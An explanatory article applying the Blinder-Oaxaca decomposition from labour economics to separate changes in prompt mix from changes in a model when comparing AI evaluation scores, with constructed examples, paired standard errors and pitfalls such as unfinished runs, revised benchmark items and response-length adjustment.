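# Separating changes in the prompt mix from changes in the model: the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition applied to AI evaluation scores

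## The problem and the method in one worked example

The Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition is a statistical method that splits the difference between two groups' averages into two parts. Labour economists use it mostly to study wage gaps. If men in a survey earn more than women on average, the method estimates how much of the gap is associated with differences in schooling, work experience and other measured characteristics, and how much remains between men and women who share those characteristics. The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluation, where we can't tell from average scores alone whether a difference between two versions of a model comes from changes in the model, the prompts, or both.

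In this constructed example, a company grades its assistant's answers to three kinds of user prompts. While the old version was running, half the prompts were simple questions, 30% were coding problems and 20% were long tasks. After the new version was released, users sent fewer simple questions, and the share of long tasks doubled to 40%.

| Kind of prompt | Share, old | Share, new | Success rate, old version | Success rate, new version |
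|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 50% | 30% | 90% | 92% |
| Coding | 30% | 30% | 70% | 78% |
| Long tasks | 20% | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Evaluation score | | | 74% | 73% |

The bottom row gives each version's evaluation score, which is its average result over a set of prompts, here the percentage of answers that succeeded. The prompt mix is the share of each kind of prompt in the set. A version's score is the sum of its success rates, each multiplied by the share of prompts of that kind: 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 74 for the old version, and 0.3 × 92 + 0.3 × 78 + 0.4 × 55 = 73 for the new one. The new version is better at simple questions and coding and much better at long tasks, but its score is one point lower.

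Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, a name that *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) traces to a 1951 paper by E. Simpson. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines it as an association between two variables that reverses or disappears within subgroups, as when a drug looks beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives an example closer to evaluation scores. One university department admits a smaller fraction of its applicants than another, yet it admits a larger fraction of the science and engineering applicants and a larger fraction of the humanities applicants. This can happen when a larger share of its applicants comes from the group that both departments admit at a lower rate.

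If both versions had faced the same mix of prompts, the new version would have scored higher, whatever the mix, because its success rate is higher on every kind of prompt. On the old mix it would have scored 80.4%, a lead of 6.4 points. But the new version succeeds on 92% of simple questions and only 55% of long tasks, so each percentage point of traffic that moves from simple questions to long tasks lowers its score by 0.37 points. A shift of a little over 17 percentage points is enough to cancel the lead, and the shift in the example is 20 points.

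Large differences between categories are common in real evaluations. On the preference-based leaderboard examined in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), none of eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, yet three of them were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Another model, minimax-m1, won 138 comparisons in mathematics and lost only 30, but mathematics was too small a share of the data for this to affect its overall rank much. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of open-weight models with nearly equal accuracy in English. The median gap within a pair was 1.24 percentage points overall, but 4.70 points when compared by subject and 5.02 by skill. Both papers show that the weight given to each category matters, but they compare different models, not successive versions of one, and neither shows a score reversing over time.

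Averages can also mislead when the prompts don't change. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compared models before and after training meant to make them fairer on a chosen attribute. Across all contexts combined, the training did not appear to harm fairness on other attributes. But in ambiguous contexts alone, fairness got significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox too, but it is a milder effect than the fall from 74 to 73. On a fixed set of prompts, a gain in one context can hide a loss in another, but the average can fall while every context improves only if the prompt mix changes.

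### Splitting the one-point fall

To separate the effect of the prompt mix from that of the model, an evaluator needs the score that one version would get on the other version's prompt mix. This score is a counterfactual mean, and it is not in the table. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with two hospitals, one of which has a higher death rate. Its patients may be sicker or its care may be worse, so a data scientist there asks what its death rate would be if it gave its current care to the other hospital's patients.

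The old version's success rates are 90, 70 and 40%. On the new mix, with shares of 30, 30 and 40%, it would have scored 27 + 21 + 16 = 64%. Taking each difference as new minus old, the change in mix alone contributes 64 − 74 = −10.0 points, since both scores use the old version's success rates. The change in model alone contributes 73 − 64 = +9.0 points, since both scores use the new mix.

In symbols, write w₀ and w₁ for the share of a given kind of prompt in the old and the new mix, and r₀ and r₁ for the old and the new version's success rate on it. The sign Σ means "add up over all kinds of prompt". Then

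new score − old score = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × r₀ + Σ w₁ × (r₁ − r₀)

The first sum is the explained part, the part of the difference due to the change in the prompt mix. It comes to −0.20 × 90 for simple questions, nothing for coding and +0.20 × 40 for long tasks, which makes −10.0. The second sum is the unexplained part, due to different performance on prompts of the same kind. Here it comes to 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 15 = 9.0. (The two names are a legacy of economics and fit model versions rather badly, because in this example the "unexplained" part is the improvement in the model, which is presumably what the evaluator wanted to know about.)

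The old version is the reference in this split, meaning that its success rates set the value of the change in mix. The new version could serve just as well. It would have scored 80.4% on the old mix, so the model accounts for the rise from 74 to 80.4 and the mix for the fall from 80.4 to 73:

new score − old score = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × r₁ + Σ w₀ × (r₁ − r₀)

Now the mix contributes −7.4 and the model +6.4. Both splits are correct, and both add up to −1.0. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, calls the disagreement between them the index number problem. Quintero and colleagues show that in some data the two references give opposite signs. In this example, the prompts got harder and the model got better under both references.

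There is also a three-part version, which keeps the old version's viewpoint for both the mix and the model and puts what is left over into a term of its own:

new score − old score = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × r₀ + Σ w₀ × (r₁ − r₀) + Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (r₁ − r₀)

The last sum is the interaction. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, describes it as accounting for both kinds of difference existing at once. Simple questions' share of traffic fell by 20 percentage points and the new version scored only 2 points higher on them, which gives −0.4. Long tasks' share rose by 20 percentage points and the new version scored 15 points higher on them, which gives +3.0. The interaction is +2.6, and it is positive because users moved towards the prompts on which the model had improved most.

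| Split | Due to the mix | Due to the model | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version as reference | −10.0 | +9.0 | none | −1.0 |
| New version as reference | −7.4 | +6.4 | none | −1.0 |
| Three-part | −10.0 | +6.4 | +2.6 | −1.0 |

A two-part split has no separate term for those 2.6 points. It adds them to the model part if the old version is the reference (6.4 + 2.6 = 9.0), and to the mix part if the new version is the reference (−10.0 + 2.6 = −7.4). Jann also gives a reverse three-part formula, which takes the new version as its starting point and subtracts the interaction. Here it gives −7.4 + 9.0 − 2.6.

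### From the table to a regression

A table works well for three kinds of prompt, but real prompts differ in many ways at once. A table with three kinds, ten languages and five length bands has 150 rows, many with almost no prompts. Some features, such as length, are numbers with no natural categories. The Blinder-Oaxaca method therefore replaces the table with a regression.

A regression is an equation that predicts an outcome from one or more features. Here the outcome is whether an answer succeeds, and a prompt feature is any property that a prompt has before a model answers it, such as its topic or its length. (Statisticians would say "covariate".) Suppose that the company had recorded only the length of each prompt, in hundreds of words, and that the best-fitting line for the old version was

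predicted success rate = 90 − 4 × length

The 90 is the intercept, the prediction when the feature is zero. The −4 is the coefficient, the change in the prediction for each extra hundred words. A prompt of 400 words therefore gets a prediction of 74%. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit the line, finds the intercept and coefficient that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The fitted line's prediction at the average length exactly equals the average score, so if the old version's prompts averaged 400 words, its score was 74%.

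Suppose also that the new version's line is 91 − 3 × length and that its prompts averaged 600 words, so its score is 73%. Prompts grew by 200 words on average, which lowers the score by 8 points at the old version's rate of −4 points per hundred words. The remaining difference is +7 points. The higher intercept adds 1 point, and the coefficient's change from −4 to −3 adds 6, one for each hundred words in the new average length. The total is again −1.

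The general formula does the same for any number of features. Let x₀ and x₁ be the average of a feature over the old and the new version's prompts, b₀ and b₁ its coefficients in the two versions' regressions, and a₀ and a₁ the two intercepts. The sums now run over features:

new score − old score = Σ (x₁ − x₀) × b₀ + [(a₁ − a₀) + Σ x₁ × (b₁ − b₀)]

The explained part is the difference in feature averages times the old version's coefficients. The unexplained part, in square brackets, is the difference in intercepts plus the differences in coefficients, each multiplied by the new average of its feature. The explained part is also called the "composition effect" or "endowments effect". The unexplained part is also called the "coefficient effect" or, in the survey *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010), the "wage structure effect". If the new version is the reference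 instead, the explained part uses b₁ and the unexplained part uses x₀.

Kinds of prompt enter a regression through indicators. An indicator for coding is a feature that equals 1 for a coding prompt and 0 for any other, so its average over a set of prompts is simply the share of coding prompts in the set. The usual practice is to leave one category out and let the intercept stand for it. With simple questions left out, the regressions for the three-category example are

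old version: 90 − 20 × coding − 50 × long task

new version: 92 − 14 × coding − 37 × long task

The intercepts are the success rates on simple questions, and each coefficient is the success rate on another kind of prompt minus the intercept (40 − 90 = −50 points for the old version on long tasks). With the old version as reference, the explained part is 0.20 × (−50) = −10.0 points, because the share of long tasks rose by 0.20 and the share of coding did not change. The unexplained part is 2 (intercepts) + 0.3 × 6 (coding) + 0.4 × 13 (long tasks) = 9.0 points, and both parts match the table.

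Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) prove in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* that this holds for any numbers in the variant that has an indicator for every category and no intercept. Each prompt belongs to exactly one category, so the indicators never overlap and least squares estimates each coefficient separately. Each coefficient then equals the success rate in its category, and the average of each indicator equals the category's share of prompts. Leaving a category out changes the individual coefficients but not the two totals.

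The regression also gives the counterfactual mean. An analyst fits it on the old version's graded answers, uses it to predict a result for every prompt the new version received, and averages the predictions. With three indicators, the average is 64%. The same steps apply with many features, but the estimate depends more on the regression being right, and the old version must have answered prompts of every kind the new version received (a condition called overlap).

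### From death rates to wage gaps

The table version of the method comes from demography and is older than the regression version. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published it in 1955 in "Components of a Difference between Two Rates". Demographers had long known that a population with many old people can have a high death rate even if people of every age are healthy for their years. Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates into a part due to their composition, for example by age, sex and race, and a part due to their different rates within the same group. She also gave a three-part form with an interaction term. Her two-part form uses the average of the two populations as the reference. In the three-category example, this gives −8.7 for the mix and +7.7 for the model, halfway between the splits above.

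Two papers introduced the regression version in 1973. *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* (Oaxaca, 1973) estimated the extent of discrimination against women workers in the United States. Blinder (1973) studied the wage gaps between white and black men and between white men and white women, and concluded that discrimination of various sorts ultimately accounted for 70% of the race gap and all of the sex gap. Neither paper cites Kitagawa, according to the history in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025), and the two papers do not cite each other, although Blinder thanks Oaxaca in a footnote.

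Some recent authors name the method after Kitagawa, Blinder and Oaxaca. Oaxaca and Sierminska object that Kitagawa's procedure and the regression procedure are identical only when the outcome is yes-or-no, every feature is a set of categories, and the regression is linear. The three-category example meets all of these conditions, but an example that included prompt length as a numeric feature would not. The yes-or-no condition, which reflects Kitagawa's focus on rates, seems to matter less for an evaluator than the others. If graders gave marks from 0 to 10, the coefficient on a category indicator would be the average mark in that category, and the arithmetic would be the same.

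In the wage studies, "explained" meant explained by differences in qualifications. With men as the reference group, an economist estimates what women would earn on average if their schooling and experience were rewarded at the same rate as men's. The gap between men's average pay and that estimate is the explained part, and the gap between the estimate and women's actual average pay is the unexplained part. In an example from Fortin and colleagues, using American data for 2000, the gap in average log wages was 0.233, which puts men's typical pay about 26% above women's. Measured characteristics accounted for 0.197 of it, and the remaining 0.036 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

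Many economists have read the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination. That reading was never secure because, as Jann points out, the unexplained part also absorbs the effect of anything the survey failed to measure. Even with a perfect survey, people would still disagree about which characteristics to include. In *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, Oaxaca lists agreeing on the relevant qualifications as the first difficulty. The explained part has limits too, since Fortin and colleagues stress that a decomposition quantifies contributions "in an accounting sense" and may do little to reveal the mechanism behind them. If 10 points of a fall in the score go with a shift towards long tasks, we still don't know why the old version failed at long tasks or why users began to send more of them.

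### When the groups are model versions

The formulas are not specific to wages. According to Oaxaca's lecture notes, the approach applies to any two categories of observations, such as workers in York and workers in Manchester. Researchers have since used it to study health and education. But no published study appears to have applied it by name to successive versions of a language model, so applying what economists have learnt about its pitfalls requires some care.

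An evaluator has a major advantage over an economist, because the evaluator can choose which version answers which prompt. An economist sees each worker's wage in only one group, and cannot reassign a worker's sex to find out what the same person would have earned in the other. Fortin and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat the unexplained part as the causal effect of group membership, and they note that random assignment, which would settle the matter in principle, is hardly ever available in such studies. An evaluator can assign new prompts to the two versions at random, or have the old version answer the same prompts that the new version received (a replay). The evaluator could then measure the old version's score on the new mix instead of relying on the regression's estimate of 64%.

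The comparison is also cleaner for models than for wages, because running an old model on a new prompt doesn't change the new model's answer. The wages of non-members, by contrast, are a poor guide to what union members would earn if there were no unions, since abolishing unions would change those wages too.

But one of the economists' worries does carry over. Fortin and colleagues warn that the characteristics in a decomposition may themselves be results of group membership, as when the prospect of lower pay affects how much schooling women get. Similarly, if users send more long tasks because they have noticed that the new version can handle them, the change in the model has caused the change in the prompt mix. The explained part of −10.0 is still correct as accounting, but it would be odd to describe it as unrelated to the release. On a test set that the evaluator put together, users'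 reactions don't affect the mix, and any change in it comes from the evaluator's choices.

Once a company retires the old version, the evaluator can no longer rerun it and has only its graded answers to work with. The evaluator is then in much the same position as the economist with a wage survey.

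## When both versions answer the same test items

If both versions answer exactly the same test items, the prompt mix has not changed. The explained part is therefore zero whichever version is the reference, and the unexplained part is the whole difference in scores. An evaluator with two complete runs of a fixed benchmark can find the total effect of the model change by subtracting the old score from the new one.

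The proof takes two lines. As before, x₀ and x₁ are the averages of a feature over the old and the new version's prompts, and b can now be any coefficient at all:

x₁ = x₀ for every feature, because both are averages over the same items

explained part = Σ (x₁ − x₀) × b = 0, so unexplained part = new score − old score

The choice of reference affects only b, which is multiplied by zero when both versions answer the same items. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) gives a more general formula that lets the analyst mix the two sets of coefficients differently for each feature. In that formula too, each feature's contribution to the explained part is the difference in its averages times a coefficient, so equal averages give zero. The interaction term in the three-part version is zero for the same reason. The two references can give opposite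 signs, as in the data of Quintero and colleagues, only if the feature averages differ.

If the company in the three-category example had run both versions on one fixed test with the old prompt mix, the whole gain, from 74% to 80.4%, would have been due to the model.

### Which assumptions hold

Two of the conditions that economists worry about hold here by design. The first is overlap, which holds because both versions answered every item and therefore every kind of item. The second is that prompts with the same measured features should be equally difficult in other respects too. This holds because the evaluator compares each item with itself, so whatever makes it hard is the same for both versions.

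A test with similar items doesn't offer that protection. If the company wrote new items for the new version and kept the shares of the three kinds the same, the explained part would still be zero. But if the new coding problems were harder, the unexplained part would include the extra difficulty, and the new version would look worse than it is.

The usual standard errors for a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition assume that the two groups are independent samples, like men and women in a survey. When both versions answer the same test items, their scores are correlated, because an item that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one. The score difference is still correct, but its standard error is wrong, usually too large.

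The regression adds no information about the total. It can describe how the 6.4 points are spread over kinds of prompt, but so can a table of success rates. A different regression, which gives each question its own effect on the score, does suit this kind of data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that with two models, this regression leads to the same test as taking the difference on each question.

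### Item-by-item differences

The evaluator should therefore subtract the old result from the new one on each item. If answers are marked right or wrong, the difference is +1 for an item that only the new version got right, −1 for one that only the old version got right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is the change in the score.

Take a constructed test of 1,000 items on which the new version gains 90 items and loses 50.

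| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 690 | 50 | 740 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 170 | 260 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 74% to 78%, or by 4.0 points. The standard error measures how much this figure would typically vary if the evaluator drew another 1,000 items from the same source and ran both versions again. It is the standard deviation of the item differences divided by the square root of the number of items. The squared difference is 1 for the 140 items that changed and 0 for the rest, so

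paired standard error = √[(0.14 − 0.04²) / 1,000] ≈ 1.2 points

An evaluator who wrongly treated the two runs as independent would instead add up the variances of the two scores:

unpaired standard error = √[(0.74 × 0.26 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 1,000] ≈ 1.9 points

The 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 1.7 to 6.3 points with the paired standard error and from 0.3 to 7.7 with the unpaired one. Both intervals exclude zero, but with a slightly smaller gain, only the paired interval would. If the new version had gained 85 items and lost 55, the rise of 3.0 points would be about 2.5 paired standard errors but only 1.6 unpaired ones. Matching the paired precision with two separate samples would take roughly 2,600 items per version.

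The reason is covariance, the tendency of two results to move together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the variance of a difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance. In the example, the two versions' results have a correlation of about 0.62, so including the covariance cuts the variance of the difference by more than half. Miller calls this reduction "free", since the evaluator already has the item-level results.

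How much pairing helps depends on the models and the test. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach conventional significance in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but 5 of the 15 differences between models were significant with or without pairing. Those were different models with modest scores. Two successive versions of one model may well agree on more items, and pairing would then help more.

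Several standard tests work directly on the item differences. McNemar's test uses only the items that changed and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 90 to 50 would be if gains and losses were equally likely. A permutation test randomly flips the signs of the item differences many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Chandrahas (2026) offers both in *evalci*, a free Python library that takes a table of results by item. An evaluator can't run either test with only the two overall scores, which is a good reason to save the item results.

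The explained part is exactly zero for these 1,000 items, and the standard error of 1.2 points reflects uncertainty about whether the gain would carry over to other items and other runs. Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the items at hand, as in Wang's examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems. In that case, the choice of items is no longer a source of error, which leaves only the randomness of the models' answers.

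### Related items and repeated answers

The formula above assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue. A reading test may have five questions about each passage, and a multilingual test may contain each question in ten languages. If the new version misreads a passage, it may answer all five questions wrong.

In that case the evaluator should add up the differences within each group of related items before squaring. With d for an item's difference and d̄ for the average difference,

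clustered standard error = (1 / number of items) × √[Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (d − d̄))²]

Suppose the 1,000 items were 200 passages with five questions each, and the results on all five questions always changed together. The new version would then have gained 18 passages and lost 10. The standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 1.2, and the rise of 4.0 points would no longer be clearly distinguishable from zero. Questions in real groups rarely change together so uniformly. For single-model scores, Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

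Accounting for clustering among questions can change whether a difference between two versions of a model is statistically significant. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained an existing model to write in a shorter, plainer style and tested it before and after on the same 8,139 questions about social groups. The questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so the right response is "unknown". Three training runs raised the share of questions that the model answered anyway by 1.34, 0.46 and 0.65 percentage points. All three increases were significant in tests that treated the questions as independent. But the questions come from only 264 templates, and when Han resampled whole templates, the intervals for the two smaller increases included zero.

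Another source of error is that a model can answer the same item differently each time. The evaluator can reduce this error by running each item several times and using the share of correct answers as the item's result. Miller calculates that if the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per item cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of items still adds variance. Answers to the same item are related, so ten answers to each of 1,000 items don't count as 10,000 independent results.

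Averaging repeated answers to each question can help more in paired comparisons, because pairing already removes much of the variation between questions. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to the paired standard error than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

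Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. At temperature zero, a question the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a question at 40% may become one it always gets wrong. Scores then differ more between questions, and the average score can shift as well.

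### Gains and losses in Llama and Qwen

A small change in the score can result from many larger changes on individual items that mostly cancel out. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two updates of small open models, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Each of the four models answered the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro items ten times at a temperature of 0.7. There were 500 items each in physics, law, psychology and economics.

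Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology to decide whether an item had really changed. Therapists use the index to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. Here, it is the change in an item's success rate divided by the standard error of that change, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable. In practice, an item had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten to count.

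| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, old version | 37.0% | 44.9% |
| Score, new version | 38.6% | 47.7% |
| Items reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

Qwen improved on 306 items and got worse on 254, and its gain of 2.8 points is mostly the net result of these changes. Among the Qwen items that changed reliably, the median shift was nine answers out of ten. The Llama figures need more caution because they are inconsistent within the paper. The percentages in the table amount to 426 changed items, but elsewhere the paper reports 321 better and 270 worse, a total of 591. On either count, Llama got worse on nearly as many items as it improved on.

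Some of this movement is regression towards the mean. The new version can't improve on items the old version always got right, or do worse on items it always got wrong, so we should expect some losses on easy items and some gains on hard ones. Regression doesn't easily explain the pattern across subjects, though. Llama 3.1 lost more physics items than it gained, whereas Qwen 3 gained in physics and lost in law.

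A test with more law questions would probably have shown a smaller gain for Qwen, although the explained part of that gain would still have been zero. Giving both versions the same test keeps the mix constant, but the evaluator's choice of mix still affects how large the improvement appears.

The study also shows the value of repeated answers. When the two Llama versions answered each item once at temperature zero, 329 items switched between right and wrong, but a quarter of those showed no reliable change over ten answers. Of the 425 items that did change reliably over ten answers, 42% didn't switch in the single-answer comparison.

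### Unfinished runs

When both versions are supposed to answer the same test items, a nonzero explained part means that either the two scores cover different items or one of the "prompt features" is not fixed in advance. When the items differ, the most common reason is probably that some runs don't finish and the evaluator leaves them out.

In a constructed example, a test has 800 easy and 200 hard items. Both versions succeed on 80% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, so each would score 70% if it finished everything. But the new version is slower and runs out of time on half the hard items. Suppose the 100 hard items it finishes are typical, so both versions succeed on 30% of them. The comparison then depends on how the evaluator treats the 100 unfinished items.

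| Treatment of the 100 unfinished items | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the new version's score only | 70.0% | 74.4% | +4.4 |
| Left out of both scores | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 |
| Counted as wrong | 70.0% | 67.0% | −3.0 |

The 4.4-point rise comes entirely from the change in mix. Easy items make up 80% of the old version's scored items and 88.9% of the new version's, and each percentage point that moves from hard to easy adds half a point to the score. If the evaluator has recorded which items are hard, a decomposition will put all 4.4 points in the explained part. Otherwise, it will put them in the unexplained part, where they will look like an improvement in the model.

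A difference of zero means only that the new version does no better or worse, on average, on the items it finishes. For most purposes the fall of 3.0 points is more informative, because a user whose task runs out of time doesn't get an answer. If failures are counted as wrong, both versions again have results on all 1,000 items, so the explained part returns to zero.

Benchmarks treat failed runs differently. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, counts crashed and missing runs as failures. *EverydayBench* (2026) excludes attempts that end in a timeout or a technical failure and repeats the task until a run finishes cleanly. That keeps every task in the score but doesn't penalize a version that often times out. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) replaced several hundred runs that ended because of infrastructure problems, such as a failed connection to the model, but counted timeouts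 and memory failures against the agent. This seems the best rule for comparing versions, because slowness is evidence about the model and an unreliable connection isn't.

If a result is permanently missing, the evaluator can still put bounds on the score. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) specifies that if a run still can't be scored after a rerun, its summaries will report two scores, one counting the run as a failure and the other as a success. Doing this for the 100 unfinished items would put the new version's score between 67% and 77%, a range too wide to show whether it improved.

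In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that timeouts accounted for more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. For GPT-5.4, a 20-point gap between two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) closed when the agents got more time. A score that counts timeouts as failures therefore depends on the time limit, so the limit has to be the same for both versions.

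Refusals cause the same problem. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) counts timeouts as incorrect but leaves refusals out of its pass rate. If a new version refuses more of the hard questions, its pass rate can go up even if it solves no more questions than the old one.

In Han's study, the model gave a stereotyped answer to 535 of the ambiguous questions after further safety training, down from 1,397. It had stopped answering most of the questions, and 517 of the 535 remaining stereotyped answers were to questions that had received one before. But among the questions it did answer, the stereotyped share rose from 86% to 93%, so an evaluator who looked only at that share might wrongly conclude that safety training had made the model more prejudiced. Both versions answered only 564 of the 1,631 questions that at least one of them answered.

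When two sets of scored items overlap only partly, neither the paired nor the unpaired formula applies without changes. Han's software checks the item identifiers before it chooses a test. It allows paired tests for identical sets and independent tests for sets with no shared items. For partly overlapping sets, it uses a resampling method that accounts for the overlap. Checking the identifiers is easy and would catch many of these problems.

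### Conversations with several turns

In a test with several turns, both versions may receive the same opening prompt but different later prompts. The second prompt includes the model's first answer and a real or simulated user's reply to it.

Suppose a test has 100 programming tasks and the user asks for a correction whenever the first attempt fails. The old version solves 60 tasks at the first attempt and 20 of the remaining 40 at the second. The new version solves 80 at the first attempt and 6 of the remaining 20 at the second. The success rate on second turns falls from 50% to 30%, but the total number of tasks solved rises from 80 to 86. The new version's second turns are harder because only the most difficult tasks reach them.

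The simplest solution is to score the whole conversation as one item. The features should then come from the opening prompt or the written scenario, which are the same for both versions, so the explained part is zero again. If an evaluator scores each turn separately, the standard error should account for the correlation between turns in the same conversation.

Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the history, so that both versions reply to the same earlier turns. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a related technique to find out how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. The researchers replaced the earlier replies with a neutral text and compared the outcome with that of the original conversation. Because the neutral text was shorter, they also tried repeating it until it matched the length of the original reply. A fixed history makes the prompts identical, but the test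 then no longer measures how each version handles its own earlier mistakes, which may be much of what a multi-turn test is for.

Simulated users also make errors. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), an audit of 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The researchers excluded a run from a measure only if the wrong decision could have changed the result on a criterion that the run failed in that measure. Keeping every run would have changed each completion or trust rate by at most 0.8 points, so the errors had little effect on the averages in that study.

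Live comparisons can mix conversations even more. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, a newly selected model can receive a reply from earlier in the session as context. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes are the first in their session. An analyst could avoid these earlier replies by using only those votes, but would lose the later parts of conversations.

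### Revised items

An item can keep its name while its content changes. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks, which they repaired for version 2.1. In one database task, the checking program required the database file to remain identical byte for byte, but this requirement was missing from the instructions until the repair. In other tasks, the memory or time limit was too tight for even a correct solution to run reliably.

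The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions of the test. The order of the agents stayed much the same, but some moved by up to three places. The best-fitting line through the results was

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the original tasks would be expected to score about 64.5% on the revised ones. If an evaluator compared an old model's published score on version 2.0 with a new model's score on version 2.1, about 4.5 points of apparent progress could come from the repairs alone. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix this, because the repairs affected agents differently. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the revised test.

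If the item-level results are available, the evaluator can restrict the comparison to the 61 tasks that nobody revised. Even these tasks may have changed without anyone editing them. Of the repaired tasks, 43% needed repair partly because something outside the test, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since its release. Changes to the grader or the test software can have a similar effect even if every task stays the same. Running both model versions on the revised test avoids this problem, if the old version is still available.

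The labels on the items have to stay the same too. If an evaluator uses an automatic classifier to identify coding prompts and improves it between the two runs, the same 1,000 prompts may be labeled 30% coding in the old data and 25% in the new. The decomposition will then show a change in mix that never happened. A sensible way to handle this is to relabel the old data, as Arena did, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, when it narrowed its definition of coding prompts in October 2025 to exclude text that merely looked like code.

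### Response length as a control

Even with identical items and labels, an evaluator can mistakenly create an explained part by treating a feature of the response as a feature of the prompt. Response length is the usual example.

In the earlier test of 1,000 items, the score rose from 74% to 78%. Suppose that the old version's answers averaged 200 words and the new version's 300, and that in the old version's regression each extra hundred words is associated with a success rate 3 points higher. If the evaluator includes response length as a feature, the explained part is +3 points and the unexplained part is +1. Three quarters of the gain then appears to come from a change in the prompts, even though the prompts were identical and the longer answers are a change in the model.

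Chatbot Arena's style control is the best-known adjustment of this kind. The site rates models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for the style of the two answers:

chance that A beats B = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + Σ style coefficient × style difference)

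The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The style differences are differences in answer length and in the amount of formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers, so 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) count as nearly equal and 20 and 40 as very different. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

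Response length is partly a result of the choice of model, and part of the model's effect on the vote passes through it. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator. Li and colleagues describe length as a confounding variable, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) uses the same term for a similar leaderboard. The term is misleading because a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, whereas length comes after the choice of model. Prompt difficulty would be a confounder if harder prompts tended to go to one of the models.

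AlpacaEval gives every model the same 805 instructions, and another language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The prompts therefore don't differ between models. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat answer length as a mediator and state that their adjustment estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero.

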